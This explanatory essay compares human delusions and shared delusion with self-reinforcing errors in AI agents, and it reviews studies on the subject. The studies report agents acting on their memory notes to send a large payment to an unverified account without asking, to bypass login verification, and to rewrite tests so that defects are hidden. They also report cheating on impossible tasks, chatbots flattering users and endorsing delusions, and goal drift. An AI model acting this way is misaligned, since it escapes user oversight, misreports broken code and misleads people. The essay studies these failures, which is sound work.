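In a new session, the work arrives in a user's message, and nothing in the context suggests that the model wrote it. But the model's parameters are the same. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain function returns its results in alphabetical order. It will write code that relies on that order, and in a new session it will probably read the code and find nothing wrong. Methods that look for signs of the model's uncertainty can also fail, because the model may be quite sure about the function. A different model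 might not share the mistake.

Song gives an example from the paper's own preparation. A new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers that didn't agree, but missed that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. Another new session found those when asked to check the references. Both sessions had a fresh context, so the specific request probably made the difference.

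If a new session loads the agent's memory files, it also loads the note "Cause: time zone setting", so the reviewer starts from the conclusion it is supposed to check. If the session loads nothing, the reviewer may lack the error log that would show the conclusion is wrong. To check a claim about a particular server, the reviewer needs the log without the earlier interpretation.

### Comparing the blind spot with the second factor

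Cold water in the ear can lead to the rejection of a false claim about whose arm it is, and the word "Wait" can do the same for a false claim about a sum, though neither provides evidence about the claim. This suggests that the ability to judge the claim was there but wasn't working properly. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* notes that some two-factor theorists describe the second factor as a performance error instead of a bias or a deficit. Of the two-factor accounts, theirs is the most similar to the blind spot, because a performance error is a failure to apply an ability that the person has.

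The proposed causes are quite different. Coltheart and colleagues associate the second factor with abnormalities in the right frontal lobe, while Tsui blames a shortage of training examples in which a writer makes a mistake and corrects it. A model with the blind spot isn't damaged and may just be continuing its reply in the way its training made likely.

The source of a claim may also matter. The models in Tsui's experiment often corrected an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own. A general impairment in evaluating beliefs should also affect how someone judges other people's claims. Researchers could test for this impairment by asking someone with the Capgras delusion to judge a stranger's story about an impostor, with the same evidence for and against it as their own. If the patient rejected the stranger's story and kept their own, the delusion would look more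 like the models' blind spot. But a one-factor theorist could also explain that result, because the patient has the strange experience only with their own spouse.

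## Claims that come back from other people or agents as confirmation

When a person or an agent asks someone else to check a claim, the other may only repeat it. To the one who asked, the repetition then looks like a second opinion. In an extreme clinical case, two people come to hold the same delusion.

### Shared delusion

The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret named this condition *folie à deux*, or madness shared by two, in 1877. Usually one person, the primary, has a psychotic disorder, and someone close to them, the secondary, adopts their delusional belief. Suppose the widow's sister moves in and hears about the poison every day. After a few months, she says the tea tastes bitter to her too. The widow can now cite her sister as a witness, although her sister might never have noticed the taste if she hadn't heard about the poison.

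Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005 and compared them with an earlier review of 61. More than half of the newer cases were couples. Reports mentioned social isolation in 27 of the 42 newer cases and 53 of the 61 older ones, so there was often nobody nearby to disagree. But in the newer cases, 12 of the 42 people who took on someone else's delusion also had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression. Some of them might have become ill anyway, and the other person may have affected only the timing.

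In the original description, the secondary was otherwise healthy and recovered soon after leaving the primary. If secondaries reliably recovered this way, it would be good evidence that hearing the belief from someone else keeps it going, but the data on recovery are poor. Arnone and colleagues list separation as the only treatment for 8 secondaries and separation with medication for 13, but they don't tabulate recoveries. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, the secondary improved much more than her sister once they were in different hospital units, although both received antipsychotics.

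*Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (2019) found that the 18 of 45 children who were initially separated from the adults involved had the same symptom outcomes as the other children. Doctors may have separated the worst cases, which would hide a benefit of separation. In *‘Come share my world’ of ‘madness’*, Menculini, Moretti and Tortorella (2020) found only 9 suitable papers among 834 records, with conflicting results for different treatments.

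The way shared delusion is diagnosed may also make separation look more effective than it is. The medical reference StatPearls advises clinicians to consider another diagnosis if the delusions don't disappear when the partners are apart, so some cases in which separation fails may no longer count as shared delusion.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two people or agents is evidence only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes. If someone tells their sister that their tea is poisoned, and she then tastes it and agrees, her report is weaker evidence than if she had tasted the tea before hearing about the poison.

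Suppose two agents look into a failed data export, and each is right 80% of the time when it investigates for itself. Agent A blames the time zone setting. Agent B agrees, but there is a probability $c$ that it just repeated A's answer. B's agreement multiplies the odds that the time zone is to blame by

$$\frac{c + (1-c)\times 0.8}{c + (1-c)\times 0.2}$$

If the chances were even at the start, A's report alone brings them to 80%. The table shows what B's agreement adds.

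| Probability that B repeats A | Chance that the time zone is to blame |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 1 | 80% |

Two agents that run on the same model may misread an error log in the same way without ever communicating. Their agreement then provides as little evidence as if one had copied the other.

Suppose agent A writes "Cause: time zone setting" in a ticket, agent B copies it into a status report, and A reads the report the next day. The report correctly lists B as its writer, so A may not recognize the claim as its own.

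### A loop between a user and a chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs. Chatbots learn partly from human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot may learn to validate what a user believes. The user takes this as support from a knowledgeable outsider and states the belief more strongly. That statement enters the chatbot's context and influences its next reply.

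They illustrated the idea with 300 simulated conversations about a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played the worker, with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, with one of six personas. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in each side's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, even after allowing for each side's own earlier level. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to worker and 0.450 from worker to chatbot.

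No humans took part in the simulation, and some chatbot personas were designed to encourage paranoia. One model wrote both sides, so the simulation is better evidence about conversations between two AI agents than about those between a person and a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

### What the chat logs show

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model classified 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient.

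Mehta and colleagues then modelled how earlier messages affect later ones. For the chatbot's message number $t$, the log-odds $\eta_t$ of endorsing a delusion are

$$\eta_t = \alpha + \beta_{HC}\,z_{HC,t} + \beta_{CC}\,z_{CC,t}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chatbot's baseline, $z_{HC}$ is the accumulated influence of the human's messages, and $z_{CC}$ is that of the chatbot's own. Each $\beta$ sets how strongly that influence counts. The influence builds up and fades according to

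$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

where $u_t$ counts new delusional messages from the relevant speaker and $\lambda$ is the rate of fading. The user's messages follow equations of the same form.

The first two columns of numbers below show how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds for the affected speaker's next message and for the fifth one. They follow from the average values that Mehta and colleagues estimated. The last column shows the average accumulated influence in the actual chats.

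| Influence | On the next message | On the fifth message | Average in the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

A user's delusional message has the largest immediate effect on what a chatbot says, but that effect fades almost completely within a few replies. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its replies for much longer, so their effects add up. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this accumulated influence made the odds of endorsing a delusion more than seven times as high.

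In these conversations, a chatbot's delusional replies depended more on its having already made similar claims than on hearing the claim back from the user. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself. Per message, though, users influenced themselves almost as much as chatbots influenced themselves. The chatbots' average self-influence is higher mainly because they endorsed delusions nearly twice as often, so the effects had more chance to accumulate.

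A model in which chatbots didn't influence users fitted the data much worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because the comparison only shows that earlier messages help predict later ones. A conversation that stays on the same delusional topic for an hour would also produce this pattern, even if neither side's messages influenced the other's. An experiment could separate these explanations, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

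The labels are another weakness. Human raters mostly disagreed with the labelling model on about a quarter of the chatbot messages it flagged and a third of the user messages. When labelling a message, the model also read the three before it, so a delusional message could have made it more likely to flag the next one, which would make influence seem to last longer than it does.

The 19 participants came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots and from contacts in the media. People who discussed similar ideas and then lost interest are unlikely to be in such a sample, so it can't show how often the loop starts. At least ten mostly used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The study didn't examine what happened when a chatbot corrected or refused to endorse a delusion.

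### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples. The user has seen some data $d_0$, picks a hypothesis $h^*$ at random, weighted by current probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$, sampled as if $h^*$ were true. The user treats $d_1$ as a new observation of the world.

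Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they might get, the new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = \sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The last sum equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave the belief the users started with. On average, the users have learned nothing, but each has probably become more confident.

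For example, suppose each user starts out thinking that rules A and B are equally likely. An example fits A 80% of the time if A is true and 20% if B is true, and the reverse holds for B. After one example from the chatbot, users are on average 68% sure of whichever rule they proposed. If they keep proposing the same rule, those who proposed A and those who proposed B both approach certainty, so one group becomes nearly certain of a false rule.

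Batista and Griffiths used a well-known puzzle to test the idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a GPT-5.1 chatbot their guess and received another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8, 10, 12. That sequence fits both the guess and the true rule, so it doesn't help the participant tell them apart.

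| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in confidence is clear. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, which may have affected its average. The puzzle had low stakes, so the results are weak evidence about beliefs people care about.

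An agent could mislead itself in the same way when it delegates a search. If it asks another agent to find evidence that the time zone setting breaks exports, it may get back only the real failures that fit that explanation. If it asks why the export failed, the other agent could also return evidence about the full disk.

### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

Developers often have several agents review one another's answers to catch mistakes. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when the agents see only how the others voted. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing that three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

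It would help to block harmful switches like this one and allow those that correct a mistake. Hu points out that a switch is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter has to determine whether it was. The models' confidence and internal activity predicted this only imperfectly, with AUROC scores between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. One model's written reasons for switching predicted it no better than guessing. Hu also adjusted some models' internal activity along a direction associated with correct answers, but at moderate strengths this changed harmful and helpful switches by about the same amount.

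Hu then ran groups of 6 to 24 agents that answered a question, saw one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71 to 100% of the time, depending on the run. Groups that started mostly wrong did so 0 to 32% of the time. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranges were 94 to 100% for groups that started mostly right and 0 to 36% for groups that started mostly wrong.

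A vote before any discussion would usually have failed on the hard questions too, so the discussion didn't cause most of these errors. But it often removed the disagreement that could have warned a user. An agent's own answer can also come back to it in these groups. If one agent answers B and another switches to B after seeing that answer, the first agent sees an extra vote for B in the next round, although neither has learned anything about the question.

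Whether a group recovers depends on how many agents share the same mistake. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right, and let $\mu$ be the share of the wrong agents that chose the most popular wrong answer. If agents follow the largest group, the tipping point comes where the two groups are equal:

$$p = \mu(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}$$

If 9 of 24 agents are right and 9 of the other 15 choose the same wrong answer, the group is balanced between the two answers at $p$ = 0.375. Hu's version includes a small adjustment for confidence and gives a tipping point of about 0.37, close to where the real groups tipped. If the wrong agents were split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer could win with just over a quarter of the agents.

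Adding agents didn't help, probably because the new ones made the same mistakes. Groups that mixed models from different developers scored 60 to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71 to 77% alone. Mixing can still be useful, since a group that does worse than its best member can do better than a typical one. But different models can share a misconception that is common in human writing, and mixing them won't remove it. Hu cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which debate helped when the agents started from diverse answers and updated on well-calibrated confidence.

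Seeing some disagreement helped models keep right answers. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other agents were unanimously wrong as when those agents were divided. Hu expects a larger benefit from information that none of the agents already has, such as a retrieved document or an independent calculation. This prediction follows from the argument about filters, but the experiments didn't test it. The agents were also mostly small models that exchanged votes without arguments, so stronger agents that can examine one another's evidence might recover more often.

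## How self-reinforcing errors change an agent's goals

A false belief can change what someone spends their time on. The widow wanted a quiet retirement, but she now spends her days collecting evidence against her neighbour. She may still want only to be safe, and believe that safety requires proving him guilty. After some years, though, she may want to prove him guilty for its own sake. Her behaviour makes it hard to tell which is true. It is just as hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its goal has changed or only its beliefs about how to achieve it.

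### Three ways to send the wrong list

Suppose an agent has to send the accounts team a complete list of the day's orders every night. It could go wrong in three ways:

- **A false belief about the task.** The agent reads an old ticket and comes to believe that the team wants a list of customers. The Reflexion agent that wrote about a tomato when its task concerned a mug made this sort of error.
- **A distorted rule.** The agent knows that the team wants every order. A note from an earlier repair reads, "If the row count check fails, lower the expected count." One night half the orders are missing, the check fails, and the agent lowers the count.
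- **A changed goal.** Someone once asked the agent to keep the job under ten minutes while a server was under repair. Months later it still leaves out orders to save time, although it knows that the repair is over and that the team needs them.

Someone could tell these apart by correcting the agent and seeing what it does. If the agent misread the ticket, restating the task should fix the error. An agent with a distorted rule can already state the task, but it should drop the rule once it is told that the rule hides missing orders. An agent whose goal has changed would keep leaving out orders after both corrections.

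An agent that keeps taking a shortcut may have come to pursue speed, or it may only be repeating its earlier actions, as in self-conditioning. Blocking the shortcut would help distinguish the two, because an agent that pursues speed should look for another way to save time, while one that copies its past has no reason to. Researchers rarely run tests this thorough. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators have no agreed criterion for goal drift and still can't reliably distinguish it from acceptable adaptation to new information.

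### What a delusion does for the person

According to the aberrant salience theory of delusions, associated with the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur, faulty dopamine signalling makes irrelevant things seem important. A van outside, a closing door and a bitter taste all strike the widow as significant, and her belief that she is being poisoned seems to explain why. Lincoln and colleagues point out that this is mainly a theory of how delusions form. To explain why delusions last, Kapur and others borrow the idea from other models that a delusion goes on to guide the person's thoughts and actions.

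Theories based on reward are more useful for explaining why delusions persist. People tend to repeat whatever brings relief. If the widow has been confused and uneasy for weeks, the thought of poison ends the confusion, and the relief could strengthen the thought whatever its content. In some models, a delusion can also protect self-esteem, because a plot against her is easier for the widow to accept than the idea that people avoid her.

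The belief may also become part of her identity. If she sees herself as the woman who caught a poisoner, giving up the belief would mean losing that identity as well as an explanation. Lincoln and colleagues speculate that changing her mind gets harder with time, because the longer she has acted on the belief, the more shameful it is to abandon it. Her accusations may also drive people away, and she can then point to real hostility.

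The misery that delusions cause also counts against the relief theory. A defender can reply that relief comes at once, while the loss of a job or a friend comes later and is hard to foresee, but a persecutory delusion can cause fear straight away. The theory therefore needs evidence that the relief outweighs the fear, at least briefly. Lincoln and colleagues find few direct tests of whether a delusional explanation has such short-term benefits.

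An agent with fixed parameters can't learn from relief in this way, but it can read praise or a passing test in its context and write a note about what seemed to work.

### Harmless sessions, harmful notes

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied the later effects of such notes in six frontier models, GPT-5.6 and five from Anthropic's Claude family.

In the main experiment, a user asked for a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. Liang and colleagues then loaded the note into a new session with a much riskier task, where the agent should have asked the user or run an optional check before acting. A judge model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

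In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted some benchmark results and recorded in a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. In a new session, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It never applied the configuration in ten attempts without the note, but did so every time with it.

The table shows how often the Claude models took an unsafe action in 100 everyday tasks that called for confirmation. In some runs, the models received a transcript of the original chore instead of their note.

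| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 3% | 5% |

Although the chores all involved coding, the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding tasks. GPT-5.6 also took more unsafe actions when it had its notes than when it didn't.

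Liang and colleagues distinguish two errors. An agent overgeneralises when writing if its note covers more than the user said. It overgeneralises when reading if it applies a note beyond what the note covers. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original session $H$ justifies skipping confirmation, $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ covers, and $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent $\pi$ acts on it. The agent goes wrong in any situation $x$ where

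$$x \in \text{sc}_\pi(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H)$$

If $x$ is in $\text{sc}(m)$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. If it isn't, the agent applied the note to something it doesn't cover. For example, "Never ask for confirmation" covers a payment, so the agent made the error when it wrote the note. "The user skipped confirmation for a to-do file" doesn't cover a payment, so an agent that relied on it to approve one would have misread the note.

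Both errors occurred. The judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But transcripts also led to unsafe actions, even though a transcript only records the session and can't be too broad. Notes in the lower part of the breadth scale weren't much safer than the broadest ones, leading to unsafe actions 79% of the time compared with 86%. Checking only the wording of the notes would miss much of the risk.

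An agent could defend some of this, since a user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may well mean it generally. But the notes also made agents skip checks they could have run without involving the user, and the user had said nothing about those.

In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". Only 32 of 575 notes limited this instruction to the chore at hand, and most turned it into a lasting goal. With one such note, Sonnet 4.6 changed a login system to let people in without verification whenever the identity service timed out. It did this in all ten attempts with the note and in none without it. This is the closest the experiments come to a changed goal, because the note gives the agent something new to aim for, but it could still be a distorted rule about this user's preferences. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the agent would stop once it learned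 what the change did.

### Repairing the wrong test

The experiments on software tests show a distorted rule more clearly. An agent first worked through ten sessions in which the code was correct but the test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent often recorded this repair in its notes as a procedure. It then faced 50 safeguards for which the test was correct but the code was broken. It could not edit the code, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem.

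One broken permission check gave an unknown role the powers of an administrator. The five Claude models hid this defect in 33 of 60 attempts when they had their notes, and in none of 15 without memory. In 30 of the 33, the new test passed only if an unknown role could delete things, so fixing the code later would make the test fail.

Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the defects when it had its notes from ten sessions, 3% when it had no memory, and less than 1% when it had transcripts of those sessions. The rule it had drawn from its past actions led it to hide defects, while the record of those actions did not. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though Sonnet 4.6 hid 45% with transcripts.

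If the rule were reinforcing itself, one might expect it to grow stronger with each session. Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of defects after one session, 78% after ten and 99% after fifteen, but Opus 4.8 went from 7% to 41% and then back down to 18%. Each figure comes from only six notes, so the content of a particular note could matter more than the number of sessions before it.

Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, and Fable 5's from 18% to 19%. These figures count runs that reached a 300-message limit as honest, and memory affected how many runs reached it. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95% and Fable 5's from 22% to 34%, so Fable 5 was more affected than the first figures suggest.

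The models' notes also affected their judgement. After a user in distress asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to prefer the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. After a user complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7's notes led it to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%.

Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside what the notes should cover, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users would see such failures. The sessions were also short and scripted, and the notes loaded automatically. Still, the interactions were harmless and the notes often described them accurately, so a filter for false or malicious memories would have missed the problem.

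### Agents that inherit another agent's drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for goal drift within a single long session by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, an agent's assigned goal was to minimise its portfolio's carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit to build up the fund. It then had to notice when the fund was large enough and switch to cutting emissions. In some runs, emails from investors urged it to keep pursuing profit.

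They measured drift as

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of its budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks after the switch, and $\phi_b$ is the share it invested that way in a run without the profit phase or the emails. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the drift is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero. A second score covered failure to sell the old, polluting stocks.

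Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini about its goal at the end of runs with both a profit phase and emails, it usually gave one that departed from its instructions. Arike and colleagues connect such results to intrinsification, in which a means to a goal becomes a goal in itself. But an agent that names the wrong goal may just have lost track of its instructions and so have a false belief about the task.

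*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a version of the simulation where the goal was profit and the emails contained arguments for protecting the environment. The models hardly drifted over 30 steps. They then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The inherited history came from a single run, so another history might have had a different effect.

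In a harder version of the test, some models seemed to identify the right goal but did not fully pursue it. They put new money into the right stocks but kept their existing holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though the models may have misunderstood the task. In a related test, GPT-5 mini fell short under a vaguer prompt but followed the goal consistently once the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings, as we would expect if it had held a false belief about the task.

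The models inherited much less drift in a simulated emergency room. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect the models drifted less because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

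### Models in conversation with themselves

A model that talks to a copy of itself reads almost only text that the same model wrote. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), a report on the models' testing and safety, describes 200 such conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, each 30 turns long and with no set task. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

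When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual happened. So the spiritual end state depended on making them continue. But it also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated audits, in which Opus 4 did have a task or role. In one audit, it left its assigned role and went from describing a criminal network to writing Buddhist phrases, though few people would want it to have stayed in that role.

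*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one possible explanation, which is that each copy replies with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be over four times as effusive as the starting point.

Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and found that different models drifted towards different regions. Their separation score for model $A$, compared with the nearest other model $B$, works out as

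$$S_A = \frac{W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

where $\mu$ is the average position of a model's final replies and $W$ is their spread. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as evidence of separation, but the score can't be lower than 1. Two models with the same average and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Their other checks are more convincing. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places, and the pattern remained when the copies had no side to defend. When different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners' style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

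Conversations between copies of later Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 32% of conversations ended in the bliss state for Opus 4.1 and none did from the 4.5 generation on. Instead, 57 to 66% of conversations between copies of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 shrank to single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but in 55% of its conversations the copies talked repeatedly about being unable to finish.

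*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) nevertheless found the bliss state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as in models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The results may be compatible, because the summary doesn't list Sonnet 4.5 among the models tested and the paper uses a broader definition that includes any lasting turn to meditative language. In both sets of results, Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach the bliss state.

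Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how such a conversation affects later answers. With a finished conversation in their context, models described the world as safer and more alive. They didn't behave worse when tested with harmful requests, and those with room for improvement responded safely more often. The spiritual content may have had little to do with this improvement, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

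### Own words, long contexts and training

Context length alone explains little of the drift in the trading simulation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, most models drifted far less. When they instead replaced the agent's replies in that phase with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of sentences. But an agent that copies nonsense gets a high drift score because it fails to trade properly, so this result is good evidence that agents copy, not that they adopt a new goal. Most of the supporting correlations were also not statistically significant.

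A history can have this effect even if another model wrote it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made purchases that went against its goal after its own profit phase, but it made some when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude's. Most of the individual differences were not significant, but the drift that newer models inherited also supports this conclusion.

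Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash could abandon its own past behaviour, although it had continued GPT-4o mini's drift. The two tests differ in other ways, so they don't show that a model is influenced more by another model's history than by its own.

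An agent may be treating the record of past actions as evidence of what its goal should be. This would resemble the box game, in which an agent took its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was. If the instructions already state the goal, the agent makes the same mistake whether the past actions were its own or another agent's.

Training affects which way an agent drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow, and put arguments against the rule in code comments. When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, the model hardly drifted. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under pressure, so the direction depends on the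 model. An agent that refuses to weaken security may be returning to values it learned in training, and some developers would prefer that to obedience.

Violations tended to increase over the 12 tasks, but hostile comments and the agent's own earlier violations were both accumulating, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. Conversations between copies of a model are the clearest case of its own output causing the change, because the copies start from little more than a greeting. Even then, training seems to determine how the conversations turn out, since they turn out differently for different models.

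In the other experiments, the agent's own output matters mainly because it is text the agent then follows. A written rule influenced the agent more than a record of the same events in most comparisons, and a history from a weaker model could do as much damage as the agent's own. None of these studies gave a model the same drifting history twice, once as its own work and once as another agent's. That comparison would show whether authorship adds to the effect.

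## Outside evidence and other ways to correct an entrenched belief

An agent misled by its own history needs outside evidence to correct the error, such as a test result or an answer from the user. Therapists who treat delusions have a harder problem, because their patients have usually seen plenty of contrary evidence already and kept their beliefs.

### Therapies for delusions

In cognitive behavioural therapy, the therapist and the patient treat the delusion as one possible explanation of the patient's experiences and look for ways to compare it with other explanations. Most patients in the trials also take antipsychotic medication. Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the treated and control groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

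A 2014 meta-analysis of 33 studies by Jauhar and colleagues found that the therapy had an effect size of 0.25 on positive symptoms, which include delusions and hallucinations. The effect size was 0.57 in studies whose assessors knew which patients had received the therapy and 0.08 in studies whose assessors didn't. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from assessors expecting the therapy to work and rating patients accordingly.

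Metacognitive training is less direct. Groups of patients do exercises that demonstrate common reasoning errors, such as jumping to conclusions, without discussing anyone's own delusion at first. Penney and colleagues pooled 43 studies in 2022, not all of them randomised, and found an effect size of 0.69 for delusions but only 0.16 for the reasoning biases themselves. If the training worked by reducing those biases, one would expect a larger effect on them, so either something else in the sessions helps or the tests of bias are poor.

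### Testing a feared prediction

The widow would learn something about whether her tea was poisoned by drinking it, whereas pouring it away and staying healthy taught her nothing. Suppose she is 95% sure that the tea is poisoned, and agrees beforehand that poisoned tea would make her ill four times out of five. Each cup that leaves her well should divide the odds she gives to poison by five. Her confidence would fall to 79% after one cup, 43% after two and 13% after three. She needs to agree beforehand because otherwise she could decide afterwards that the poison works slowly.

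A small 2016 experiment supports this approach. Daniel Freeman and colleagues put 30 patients with persecutory delusions into virtual-reality scenes of an occupied train and lift. Half the patients kept up their usual defences, such as avoiding eye contact. The others dropped their defences to find out whether they were in danger. Conviction in the delusion fell about 22 percentage points further in the group that dropped its defences, an effect size of 1.3. Both groups saw the same scenes, so exposure alone can't explain the difference. But the result is only short-term, and the therapists also gave the two groups different reasons for entering the scenes.

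Freeman's group later built a longer treatment around the idea that patients need to learn that they are safe. In their Feeling Safe trial, published in 2021, they randomly assigned 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions to this programme or to befriending, in which a therapist spends a similar amount of time on friendly conversation. After six months, conviction in the delusion was about 11 points lower (on a scale of 0 to 100) in the Feeling Safe group than in the befriending group, an effect size of 0.86. The effect size looks large for 11 points, probably because every patient started at least 60% convinced, so the ratings varied little.

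Befriending is a demanding comparison because it controls for attention and company. The programme also worked on sleep, worry and self-confidence, and patients chose among these parts, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped. Some of the models that Lincoln and colleagues review predict that several of the parts would help. In one model, worry and rumination keep a delusion going. In another, the ordinary anxiety that comes with any major change of worldview is enough to stop the brain from reorganising, even after the delusion's original cause has gone. A patient who already feels a little safer might then find it easier to reconsider the delusion. Lincoln and colleagues suggest that treatment should also address the short-term benefits of a delusion, such as relief from confusion.

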